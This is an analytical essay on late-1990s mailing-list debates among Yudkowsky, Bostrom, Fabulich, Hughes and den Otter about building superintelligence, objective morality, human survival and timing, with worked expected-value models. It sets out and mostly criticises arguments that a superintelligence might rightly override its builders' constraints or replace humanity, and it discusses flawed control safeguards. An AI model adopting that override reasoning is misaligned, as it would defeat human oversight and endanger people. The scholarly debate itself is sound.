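Yudkowsky turned the argument into a guide for the public with *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he published in 1999 and updated in 2000. He began by asking what humanity's place in the cosmos is, and answered that it is the same as that of every other technological species, "to become or create our successors". The phrase covers both people who change and machines that replace them, two cases that Minsky had treated as one. Yudkowsky spent most of the opening arguing that this succession is close. He put the power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and estimated that a reader's home computer had one hundred-millionth of that. IBM had announced a machine for 2005 that would come within a factor of a hundred of the brain. After that, he thought, each round of improvement might last only months or days.

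The central argument is in section 2.5, which a later admirer of the FAQ quoted on LessWrong in *Real meaning of life has been found*. Yudkowsky explained there that he was asking "Why should I get up in the morning?", or what the intelligent choice is, not what the ultimate purpose of the universe is. He then asked whether an AI that starts with a blank slate can reason its way to any nonzero goal, and answered "Yes."

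Yudkowsky distinguished two meanings of life. The External meaning is whatever really has value, and he told Elis that, for all he knew, it could be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". The Interim meaning, for anyone who doesn't yet know the External one, is to find it out, and so to build a superintelligence that can. He applied this to himself as well as to machines. In September 2000 he wrote that, when he thought Interim goals were enough for an AI, he would have professed no other goals of his own.

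One commenter on the LessWrong post asked why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation. This seems to me the right objection. A machine that compares expected values won't pick the higher one unless it is already disposed to. Yudkowsky's machine also has to treat "I don't know what is valuable" as a problem to solve, while another machine might treat it as a reason to stop. These dispositions aren't items on a list of goals, but they still steer the machine, and a programmer has to put them there.

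### Fabulich's objection

Dan Fabulich raised a different objection in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted in March 1999 (Fabulich 1999). He argued that a goal might have value for one agent and none for anyone else, so value need not be either objective or nonexistent. He wrote that his own goals were "very real goals" even if they had no value to Yudkowsky.

Fabulich gave the example of an AI that breaks him down and uses him for spare parts. The AI may value this outcome positively and Fabulich negatively. If value is relative to an agent, both are correct, and Fabulich would be right to oppose creating any AI that would do this. Two intelligent, rational and moral beings could then be in direct conflict without either having made a mistake.

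This ruins the cancellation, because there are now three cases to consider. With probability p some things have objective value, with probability s things have value only relative to an agent, and otherwise nothing has value. The last case still drops out, but the middle one doesn't:

EV(a) = p · (objective value of a) + s · (value of a to me)

Take the earlier figures of 10 for building and 4 for refraining as the objective values. Now add that, if value is relative, building is worth −20 to Fabulich because of the spare parts, while refraining is worth 0. If p is 0.8 and s is 0.1, building scores 8 − 2 = 6 and refraining scores 3.2, so he should help to build. If p and s are both 0.4, building scores 4 − 8 = −4 and refraining scores 1.6, so he should oppose it. The ranking now depends on how likely he thinks it is that morality is objective, which is exactly what Yudkowsky had hoped to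 avoid. (The sums also assume that objective and personal value can go on one scale, and it's far from obvious that they can. But without a common scale the argument for building doesn't get through either.)

Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the text Fabulich had read was out of date. He had separated the design from objective morality altogether, and he said it made no assumption about whether goals are relative to an observer. He now had the AI assume only that one option in any choice is "most correct", and told Fabulich that "you may add 'to the AI' if you wish."

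This may be a good reply as engineering, since it explains how a machine could choose without taking a position on metaethics. But Fabulich had asked why he should want the machine built, and if its choices are correct only "to the AI", the reply gives him no reason. In the earlier version of the argument, the superintelligence would at least serve something that was right for everyone. Without that claim, the argument applies to machines but no longer gives humans a reason to act.

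In February 2000, Fabulich proposed repairing the argument by giving an AI ordinary human moral intuitions in the form "Maybe X is right", with a probability well short of 100 per cent. The AI could override them if it found a reason to. This treats concern for people as weak evidence, which seems a better response to ignorance than discarding the evidence. By that September, Yudkowsky had adopted separate plans for objective and subjective morality, and he accepted that programmers could supply default goals in case life had no meaning. He didn't credit Fabulich, though he had conceded most of what Fabulich had asked for.

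### Why unknown value should favour superintelligence

Suppose that Fabulich is wrong and value is objective, but we know nothing about what has value. Then for every goal that a superintelligence would help with, we can imagine an opposite goal that it would hinder. The ultimate good might be a universe without superintelligences. Yudkowsky's answer was that a superintelligence finds out which effects are good, in addition to having good or bad effects itself.

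Fabulich had doubted as early as December 1998 that a superintelligence could discover moral truth. Yudkowsky had admitted that no experiment can test the value of a choice and that humans cannot perceive moral facts, and he thought the problem was probably impossible for a human brain to solve. He concluded that it was "time to step beyond". But greater intelligence does not help with a problem that we cannot solve because there is no evidence. Fabulich added that a superintelligence would have to judge any new moral rule by the standards it already had, which might lead it away from the truth. A program that searches for the objective good also needs a way to recognise it, which somebody must supply too.

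Ignorance also gives a reason to keep options open. If humans might be valuable and nobody can yet tell, it would be reckless to destroy them before finding out. The argument from ignorance may therefore support careful inquiry, with humanity kept safe in the meantime. Yudkowsky objected that delay made disaster more likely, because he predicted that a single person with nanotechnology would soon be able to destroy the world and that no group could police everyone. He may have been right, but then the case for hurrying depends on estimates about weapons and the people who would evade policing, and doesn't follow by logic alone from assuming nothing about what matters.

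### Why it would act on what it finds

A superintelligence that discovered the objective good might ignore it. Fabulich asked why it wouldn't follow its own interests, meaning whatever it already cared about. He pointed out that Mother Teresa followed her interests in this sense. Bostrom also doubted that recognising what is good is enough to make someone do it.

Yudkowsky answered that "truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies". He imagined a mind that rewrites itself many times. Some of its goals rest on good reasons, and its makers simply imposed the others. At each rewrite, the mind can work out the reasoned goals again, but an imposed goal, once lost, never comes back. He put the chance at 85 per cent that reasoned goals are certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, and thought it nearly certain that they would win either way. He thought people who expected their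 future selves to go on enjoying chocolate were "simply engaging in wishful thinking".

In *Comparative AI disasters*, posted in February, Yudkowsky (1999) used a thought experiment to show how this might happen. He compared two almost identical AIs. One starts with the unexplained goal of maximising joy, and the other has reasoned its way to its goals. Each then redesigns the part of itself that stores goals. The first AI may decide that the unexplained goal is a leftover of bad design and fail to carry it over, while the second can reconstruct its goals from what it knows.

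This is a real engineering worry, but it doesn't establish what Yudkowsky wanted it to. A wish for joy isn't a lie, and no discovery refutes it. An AI that wants joy also has a good reason to copy that wish into its next version, because a version without it would produce less joy. If the AI loses the goal by accident, the true morality won't necessarily take its place. The human examples don't support his argument much either. Clever people sometimes reject goals that evolution gave them, as Yudkowsky said he had, but usually because of something else they already care about.

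Yudkowsky could also make it true by definition that a superintelligence would act on objective morality. In January 1999 he told a list member that objective morality might mean "the set of choices made by an SI", and he described it to Elis as an unknown physical object that motivates superintelligences. But a superintelligence would then be acting on objective morality even if it ground people up for no reason anyone could approve of, so the definition gives humans no more reason to welcome the result.

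Doubts about these two claims don't cancel as doubts about p did, because they affect only one of the options. Suppose success, in which the superintelligence finds what has value and acts on it, is worth 16, and failure is worth −8. If the chance of success is 75 per cent, building is worth 12 − 2 = 10, as in the first example. If the chance is 40 per cent, building is worth 6.4 − 4.8 = 1.6, and refraining, at 4, is better. Yudkowsky had shown that an agent can decide to build without knowing whether anything matters, but the agent still needs to know, at least roughly, what the machine will do. By 2004 he counted "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" among his mistakes.

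## Bostrom's 1998 defence of human survival

On 4 December 1998, Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, replied that Yudkowsky's argument was interesting but unsound. Bostrom wanted a superintelligence too, but he thought humankind should first get better at working out what to do next, and then build one in a way that let the people now alive survive and upload their minds. Over the following week they argued about whether people know anything about morality, and whether it is permissible to build a machine that favours humans.

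### What people already know

Yudkowsky's Externalism was the view that morality is an objective fact and that nobody knows what it is. Bostrom answered that people can know some moral truths while being unsure of the details. He thought that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could write down many more such truths. If so, creating a superintelligence regardless of the consequences is no longer clearly right. It might be morally better for people now alive to have a chance of surviving the Singularity, and anyone deciding when and how hard to push for it would have to consider this.

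Yudkowsky replied three hours later that he didn't know torture was wrong, and would say only that it was "not right" with a probability of at least 90 per cent. He allowed that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good, or that the victim's pain might count for nothing and the torturer's joy for something. But he thought these possibilities unlikely enough that he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". Bostrom then explained that he didn't think knowledge required complete certainty, and in a post on 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) concluded that they were "basically in agreement".

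Yudkowsky's original argument starts with an agent that gives everything a value of zero, but somebody who is 90 per cent sure about torture starts with more than that. Yudkowsky did let such probabilities limit his own conduct, and said he would not grossly violate society's ordinary rules to reach the Singularity. But he didn't apply them to what the machine might do. He denied any responsibility for the actions of an ethical superintelligence, even one he had built and whose actions he had correctly predicted. If 90 per cent certainty is enough to justify shooting a torturer, it should also make a programmer hesitate before building something he expects to hurt people.

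Bostrom's example, that torture for fun is wrong, was easier to defend than human survival, because almost nobody defends such torture, whereas Moravec and his admirers did defend the replacement of humanity. When Alejandro Dubrovsky asked why he was so confident about torture, Bostrom pointed to how wrong it seems, how many people agree, and the fact that English speakers use "wrong" for acts of that kind. He claimed only that if there are objective moral truths, this is probably one of them. Those grounds also support a ban on killing everybody. They give less support to the view that it would be wrong for humanity to die out gradually and by choice, because people disagree about whether that would be wrong at all.

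### The argument from evolution

Bostrom expected the objection that people want to survive only because of their evolutionary history. "Maybe so, but I don't see the relevance," he wrote. He argued that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, and they are still real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning had something to do with human concerns.

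Yudkowsky feared that human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as the words of somebody defending a flat Earth five hundred years ago, who says that this opinion may be an accident of evolution, but that "real" and "true" are words in a human language too. Eclipses, ships and voyages let people check their first impression of the Earth's shape, but Yudkowsky had himself admitted that no experiment can test the value of a choice. The parody therefore persuades only those who already think that goodness is as independent of people as the shape of a planet is, and Bostrom's remark about language had questioned that view.

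Behind the parody is a debunking argument. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, developed the philosophers' version, which concerns values in general. Applied to human survival, and following the five-step summary in *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's tendency to value human survival.
2. It favoured this tendency because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, and would have done so whether or not human survival is objectively good.
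3. If human survival is objectively good, people therefore believe this truth only by coincidence.
4. Nobody is justified in assuming that such a coincidence has happened.
5. So nobody is justified in believing that human survival is objectively good.

Street gives good reasons for the first two steps, at least for attachments to those close to us. Animals that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. She thinks people inherit crude tendencies rather than finished moral opinions, and that their considered values grow out of these tendencies. One example is a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young calls for a response. In her view, parents who believed they should look after their children left more of them simply because they looked after them, and the truth of the belief adds nothing to the explanation. This answers the objection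 that selection favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs.

The first step is weaker when it concerns humanity as a whole. Selection rewarded care for oneself, one's children and people likely to return a favour. Early humans could do nothing about the survival of the species, so a wish for it can hardly have been much use. It probably came later, when people reflected on their narrower attachments and extended them. Ranking humans above other creatures has a more direct evolutionary explanation. Street includes the belief that killing a human is far worse than killing an animal among the judgements that selection explains well. The argument is therefore stronger against a preference for humans over equally happy machines than against a simple wish for humanity to continue.

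Reflection doesn't exempt a value from the argument, however. People who reflect on their values can only test some of them against others, which Street compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. She also says that the problem arises for any good scientific explanation of people's values that doesn't involve moral truth, not only for Darwinian ones. The love of intelligence can likewise be explained without assuming that intelligence is objectively valuable. Curiosity helped people find food and make tools, and anyone who grows up on Vinge's novels and earns respect on a mailing list for being clever has further causes to prize cleverness.

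A value isn't trustworthy just because it escapes one source of error. An admirer of superintelligence might argue that evolution never favoured wanting machines to replace us, so this value at least can't be an evolutionary bias. But among the judgements that people could make but don't, Street mentions the idea that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and nobody finds that idea more plausible because selection didn't favour it.

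Some philosophers who believe in objective value reject the third step. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that moral attitudes did track moral facts. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, concedes to Street that they probably didn't, but denies that any match must then be a coincidence. He supposes that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made people enjoy food, sex, and seeing their children do well, and it made them value these things largely because they enjoy them. Making these things pleasant also made them good, so people's beliefs about them tend to be true. If pleasure is not usually good, Skarsaune says, then many of our values are mistaken anyway, and the evolutionary argument isn't needed to show it.

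This reply preserves much of what people care about in human survival, because most people enjoy much of their lives and would lose that enjoyment by dying. But it gives no reason to prefer a happy human to a happy machine. Skarsaune also thinks that evolved tendencies unconnected with pleasure and pain, such as favouring one's own group, influence people less and may well mislead them. According to Skarsaune's footnotes, David Enoch gives a similar reply that assumes survival is good. Bostrom could hardly have used Enoch's reply against Yudkowsky, who wanted proof of that assumption.

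Street argues against the belief that some values hold independently of everyone's attitudes, but she doesn't conclude that nothing matters. If what is good for people depends on what they would value after careful reflection, evolution explains only where their values started, and broken bones are still bad. Bostrom declined to commit himself to any theory of this kind, but his remark about human language fits one, whereas Externalism is the view Street attacks. Yudkowsky's debunking argument therefore damages his own position more than Bostrom's, because it discredits any evidence he might have had about what the objective good is.

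Bostrom's position has its own drawback, because it implies that nobody could rely on a superintelligence to discover that it ought to spare humans. Someone would have to build it to do so. Street points out that if two communities use "good" for different things, and each community's attitudes give the word its meaning, they don't actually disagree and neither is mistaken. A superintelligence that used the word in its own way would then make no error by ignoring humans.

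### Building in a concern for humans

In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Bostrom observed that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He therefore wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives tied to a moral system that "places a great value on human survival". He said openly that this would improve his own chances and everyone else's.

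Yudkowsky called it "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the machine's sense of right and wrong conflicted with the values its builders had added, and said he would rather be in another galaxy when it did. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, he warned, people might be forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and live for unimaginable lengths of time "endlessly screaming". He argued that errors in the first formulation would either cancel out or grow. He gave a 1 per cent chance that constraints on an AI would bring people to paradise when they would otherwise have been exterminated. If the builders also had to impose lasting constraints on humans who enhanced themselves, he divided that figure by 100.

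On 7 December Bostrom (1998) proposed that builders define a moral system that values human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it. He thought the superintelligence could work out how people meant their moral terms to apply, so they would not necessarily be stuck with a clumsy definition. As a further safeguard, he suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic vote. He wrote that if the builders got it wrong, "then possibly we're fucked."

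Bostrom's safeguards only work on a machine that aims to do what people meant. He had just argued that understanding what is good doesn't make anyone do it, and the same is true of understanding an instruction. The voting clause has similar gaps, since it relies on the machine to decide who counts as a human descendant and to refrain from talking the voters into what it prefers. Yudkowsky was right to warn about badly defined values, but his warning is a reason to define them well, or to wait until somebody can, and it applies equally to his own plan for a machine that looks for "correct" answers. The screaming also counts against Bostrom only if human suffering is bad. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this, because he said he was wearing his "human allegiance" hat.

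He also doubted that anybody could steer the Singularity, comparing it to a three-billion-ton truck that people couldn't stop and might get run over trying to slow down. Bostrom suggested getting into the driver's seat as early as possible, since this would become harder as the truck picked up speed. Both versions of the comparison assume that people can't control a superintelligence once it is running, but Bostrom saw more opportunity to influence it beforehand, while somebody still has to write the program.

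Bostrom had also written, in the message Yudkowsky was answering on 6 December, that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to them and let them upload, whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be just as wrong as killing children by torture, and that he was far more certain it was evil. Two days earlier he had refused to say he knew torture was wrong. If nobody knows the objective morality, nobody can be that certain that securing kindness is evil. Perhaps he meant that it is wrong to force a guess on a mind that could find out the truth, but this is also a moral judgement, and he had no more proof of it than Bostrom had of the value of human life.

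### Two arguments in case he was wrong

Bostrom said they would have to agree to disagree, and then gave two reasons for protecting humans that don't depend on his moral views.

Bostrom's first argument was that people want to survive. He thought they should give human survival special weight even if doing so were slightly immoral. In his view, Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood, and he "would not vote for that policy". In a later thread, Bostrom explained the view of rationality behind this argument. He held that it would be irrational for people to spend their lives looking for objective values if they had no wish to, and that if they most want to play computer games, playing them is rational, though not very noble.

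A slave owner can't excuse himself by saying that he wants to keep his slaves, so the word "slightly" matters. Bostrom argued that the wrong would be small because the universe has plenty of room. "Let's be generous," he wrote of the few humans who might waste resources by refusing to upload.

The second reason is that human life might turn out to have great moral value, in which case anyone who had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it would have caused something hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. The calculation resembles Yudkowsky's own wager. Suppose that keeping humanity alive takes the resources of one star in a galaxy of a hundred billion. If humans are worthless, the loss is one part in a hundred billion of what a superintelligence could achieve with the whole galaxy. If there is a 1 per cent chance that humans are worth a millionth of that total, the expected gain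 from sparing them is one part in a hundred million, a thousand times the loss.

The safeguard is insurance against a superintelligence that isn't moral, so it wouldn't be enough for Yudkowsky to reply that a moral one would see the reason for it and adopt it without being told. His better reply is that the safeguard may put much more than one star at risk, because a badly built one could produce the hell he had described. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how likely engineers are to build it badly, and neither man had much evidence about that. Bostrom hoped to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence over the Christmas holiday.

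### What a year's delay would cost

In his first post, Bostrom had imagined a case in which postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically increase everyone's chance of surviving it. He was "pretty sure" that waiting would then be right. Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom meant instead that people should push harder, given that 150,000 people die every day.

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or about 0.93 per cent of the some 5.9 billion then alive. Suppose that an immediate Singularity would save all of them. Waiting a year would then lose 55 million lives, but each percentage point it added to everyone's chance of survival would save 59 million. Delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it raised that chance by more than about 0.93 percentage points, which is a good deal less than "dramatically".

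The sum counts only people alive at the start, and it counts them equally, whether they are nine or ninety. It assumes that a successful Singularity ends death at once, for everybody, and that a year's delay changes nothing except how safe the Singularity is. It also treats the people who die during the year as certain to have survived an immediate Singularity, which overstates the cost of waiting. Let N be the number of people alive now, D the number who die during the year, p the chance of surviving an immediate Singularity, and Δ the amount that a year's delay adds to it. Waiting leaves more survivors if:

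(N − D)(p + Δ) > N · p, or Δ > p · D / (N − D)

If p is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.47 percentage points, because half the people who die while waiting would have died in the Singularity anyway. If p is above roughly 99.1 per cent, no improvement in safety could make up for the year's deaths.

Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that waiting is otherwise harmless. He thought that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first, so "delay hurts everyone". If humanity runs a 2 per cent risk of destroying itself during the extra year, the threshold in the simple version rises from 0.93 to about 2.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky also said that delay always does harm, though circumstances could change how much. That would be true only if another year of work could never make the machine safer by enough to outweigh the harm of waiting, and he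 gave no reason to think it couldn't.

He wasn't especially moved by the daily deaths himself, although he would have liked his grandparents to live to see the Singularity. He didn't morally care when it came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so, and he suspected that urgency was "a human perversion". Like Bostrom, he would accept a delay in exchange for better odds, but he wanted to make the Singularity more likely to happen, while Bostrom wanted to make people more likely to survive it.

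### From *Astronomical Waste* to the surgery analogy

Bostrom returned to the question of what delay would lose in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), this time counting everyone who could ever live. He estimated that if civilisation could settle the local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes at most about a billionth of this potential, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

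If all possible future lives count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only people now alive count, the increase has to be 0.93 percentage points. Attachment to the people one knows is therefore a reason to hurry, while impartial concern for everyone who might ever live is a reason to be extremely patient. But *Astronomical Waste* doesn't defend humans as such. Many of the lives in Bostrom's larger estimates would be simulated, and someone who counts all happy minds equally could be just as content for machines to live them.

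Bostrom repeated the contrast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, the book concludes that concern for existing people favours speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the effect on existing people in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people now die every day. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). This calculation considers only average years, and Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once.

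A second model allows people to wait while the technology becomes safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105), the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that takes a little over nine years.

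The result depends heavily on m₀. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75 per cent of the present population a year. The model matches the average remaining lifespan but places too many deaths in the near future, so it overstates the harm of short delays by a factor of about three. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent.

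Bostrom's more elaborate models mostly favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, while safety researchers study the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He was answering Yudkowsky, among others, who now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI and in 2025 published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. In 1998, by contrast, Yudkowsky cited the daily death toll and Bostrom wanted to wait.

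In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When a critic on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor as a general endorsement of speed, Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not call its focus on existing people the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He saw it as one voice in a "moral parliament". He had also planned to analyse the timing for all possible future people, but left this for later work that he said might never get done. On the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, the best time under such an analysis would be far later wherever waiting makes extinction less likely.

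## Hughes and den Otter: putting one's own survival first

Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to spare people in general, but two other members of the Extropians list, Paul Hughes and a man who signed his posts den Otter, mainly wanted it to spare their own lives. Both hoped to become posthuman, and neither objected to machines for not being human. It would therefore be hard to accuse them of favouring their species, but Yudkowsky thought they were prejudiced in favour of themselves.

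### Hughes and the Borg

Yudkowsky had written that his allegiance was to the Singularity first and humanity second, and that he acted on logic, not wishes. In *Singularity*, on 2 December, Hughes (1998) put himself first, then the part of humanity he cared about most, then the Singularity. He wrote that he would choose survival over logic every time, and that on at least three occasions his gut instinct had saved his life against all logical objections. He also wanted higher intelligence, but as a "transformation of my ego rather than a deletion of it".

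Hughes agreed that if there was no slow path to a friendly Singularity, anyone who cared about staying alive should embrace a fast one. Yudkowsky told him there was no slow path. But they disagreed about what the Singularity was for. Hughes asked Yudkowsky whether he would rather have the higher intelligence grow inside his own mind or take orders from one outside it. Yudkowsky didn't care which, as long as the intelligence existed.

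In his dispute with Hughes, Yudkowsky made his argument from no initial goals and accused people who put survival first of obeying their genes. Hughes (1998) replied in *Singularity of another kind* that "pure logic" comes from the same three pounds of grey matter as the desire to survive, so its origins are just as arbitrary. He thought that if both men's goals were accidents of evolution, he still had his awareness, which was more certain than anything else. He therefore preferred to err on the side of keeping it.

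Yudkowsky answered that being certain of something does not make it valuable. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, "but we all know which we prefer". He gave a 98 per cent probability that the Singularity was a good thing and 40 per cent that human awareness was, assuming that meaning and reality exist.

He was right that Hughes couldn't be certain. Hughes could be sure that he was aware that evening, but he was betting on whether his awareness would last and what it would become. Yudkowsky's percentages don't settle the matter, though. They measure how likely awareness and the Singularity are to be good, not how good each is, and the two conflict only if the Singularity destroys awareness. If the remaining 60 per cent is mostly the chance that awareness is worthless rather than harmful, then a 40 per cent chance that it is good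 is a strong reason to keep it.

In the same post, Yudkowsky asked what Hughes would do if he fell back in time and could cause or prevent the extermination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons. Yudkowsky knew of no question more morally ambiguous, and he refused to decide unless he had to. He said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was only willing to leave the decision to a superintelligence, and would stick to this even if he knew that everyone would die as a result.

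I think the Neanderthal question helps Hughes. A modern human has a personal reason to let the extermination happen and a Neanderthal has a personal reason to stop it, even if they agree about every fact. Someone who builds the machine also can't avoid deciding in the way Yudkowsky does, because if he knows what it will choose, handing over the choice is a decision too.

Hughes replied on 6 December by asking whether Yudkowsky would carry on as he was or let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived that day. The Borg, a species in *Star Trek*, absorb other species into a single collective mind. They have far better technology than humans and pursue what they call perfection. A person whose first loyalty is to greater intelligence needs some reason to refuse. Yudkowsky could have said that the Borg aren't intelligent in the right way, or that joining them wouldn't help anyone discover what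 has value, but he would then have needed a standard for telling good kinds of intelligence from bad ones.

Hughes explained his choice as a bet. He might develop by himself into something like an Organian, one of *Star Trek*'s bodiless higher beings, or the Borg might absorb him. Either path could have an infinite payoff, so he chose the one that kept his awareness. This argument fails because any chance of an infinite payoff has infinite expected value, so the two paths are equal in expected value. He could have argued instead that he would receive no payoff if he no longer existed.

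A month later Anders Sandberg remarked that people are already "borganisms" in a sense, since semi-independent brain systems make up a mind. Another list member then imagined reptilian minds horrified that newer parts of the brain would one day take them over. The comparison makes the fear of absorption seem narrow-minded, though a reptile with that fear would have been right about its own prospects, whatever mammals think of the outcome.

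### Den Otter's rule

Den Otter agreed with Yudkowsky about the future more than Hughes did, but drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's. Den Otter (1998) defined the Singularity as the birth of superintelligence and the effective end of the era of *homo sapiens*. He saw a considerable chance that most people would be killed, but thought there was nothing to lose by going forward, since everyone would otherwise die of old age. He thought it was rational to cause the Singularity oneself, alone or with a like-minded group, by uploading and becoming the superintelligence.

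He had been recruiting for such a group since at least September. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) pointed people to Transtopia, a list about practical ways to survive the Singularity. He planned to watch the relevant technologies, get rich by any effective means, and set up a research facility that would gradually upload and improve humans. Yudkowsky found this "too damn slow" and said he trusted humans even less than AIs. He added that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter replied that the safety of a route mattered more than its ease, and asked whether Yudkowsky, who might trust an AI more than he trusted humans, also trusted it more than himself.

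By March 1999 den Otter had turned this into a rule. He held that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because humans can't predict what it will do and would be at its mercy. A rational person will therefore delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself", he wrote. He told Yudkowsky that if objective morality required his death, it could "kiss my ass". In case war broke out on Earth in the meantime, he wanted a spacecraft that could support its passengers for at least ten years, or a basic colony on Mars, where research on uploading would continue.

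The rule applies to human Powers as much as to machines. Yudkowsky gave den Otter credit for this in November 1999, calling him the only person consistent enough to admit that anyone who doesn't want AIs to transcend shouldn't want other people to either. Most people who fear superior machines would presumably fear a superior human less, but den Otter's reasoning doesn't support that difference.

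Another member, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that somebody has to be first, so if everyone followed the rule, nobody would ever upload. He thought the question was whom to trust, and suggested lie detectors and something like an oath of office for the first candidates. Den Otter trusted nobody, because he said the most dangerous people would pass the tests and even a kind person might become a genocidal Power. He proposed instead that a small group sign a contract and transcend at the same moment, so that each member would have an equal chance.

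Den Otter's warning about kind people counts against his own plan, because every other member of the group would be the sort of Power the rule forbids. It also counts against trusting himself, because if nobody can predict what a human will want after the change, he couldn't predict what he would want. Yudkowsky said he would trust his planned AI over his own mind because he could read the AI's source code. He said den Otter trusted his own mind only because he didn't know how it worked.

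There is also a tension between having nothing to lose and delaying almost no matter what, because a mortal who waits may die first. The essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their survival should accept even riskier gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole, which is nearly the opposite of den Otter's rule. Den Otter saw the difficulty. He had signed up for cryonic suspension and hoped that science would defeat ageing without help from a superintelligence. In 2000 he called building a superhuman AI "Russian roulette", a last resort for people on a space station whose life support is failing. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette in favour of his surgery analogy.

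### Machines in 2020 or humans in 2040

Yudkowsky argued that den Otter should want AI quickly even if he cared only about himself. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it", and probably less. He thought a seed AI would most realistically reach superintelligence in 2020, and in 2006 at the earliest. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, and thought it could destroy the world. He didn't expect a human to be able to become the first Power until 2040, or 2025 at the earliest, because that required much better nanotechnology than such a war did.

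He called the way superintelligences would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought good treatment was about ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes combined. He was also almost certain that if AI Powers turned out hostile, human ones would too. Only one Power would then survive the fighting, and den Otter's chance of being that one started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred.

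To make the comparison, we also need a yearly risk of destruction, which these figures don't include. Suppose nanotechnology becomes dangerous in 2015, and each year from then on there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody destroys the world with it. The 10 per cent is illustrative, chosen because it brings the total for AI close to Yudkowsky's ceiling of 30. The world would then have to survive five dangerous years before a seed AI and 25 before human uploading.

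| Step | Seed AI, 2020 | Human uploading, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| The world lasts until then (illustrative) | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.9²⁵ = 7.2% |
| Superintelligences are friendly (Yudkowsky's figure) | 50% | 50% |
| Den Otter survives if they are hostile | 0% (illustrative) | 1% (Yudkowsky's upper limit) |
| Den Otter survives overall | 30% | 3.6% |

The last line for uploading is 0.072 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01). On these numbers, AI gives den Otter about eight times the chance that uploading does. Assuming that the Powers are more likely to be hostile hardly strengthens the case for uploading, because the same chance of friendliness applies to AIs and humans. AI remains the better choice until that chance falls below about 0.14 per cent. This explains why Yudkowsky could say that den Otter should prefer AI almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

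The yearly risk matters much more. At 1 per cent a year, the totals are 48 per cent for AI and 39 per cent for uploading. At zero, they are 50 and 50.5 per cent, and den Otter might as well wait, provided he doesn't die of another cause in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes the same trade-off for humanity as a whole. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which a superintelligence could reduce. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks.

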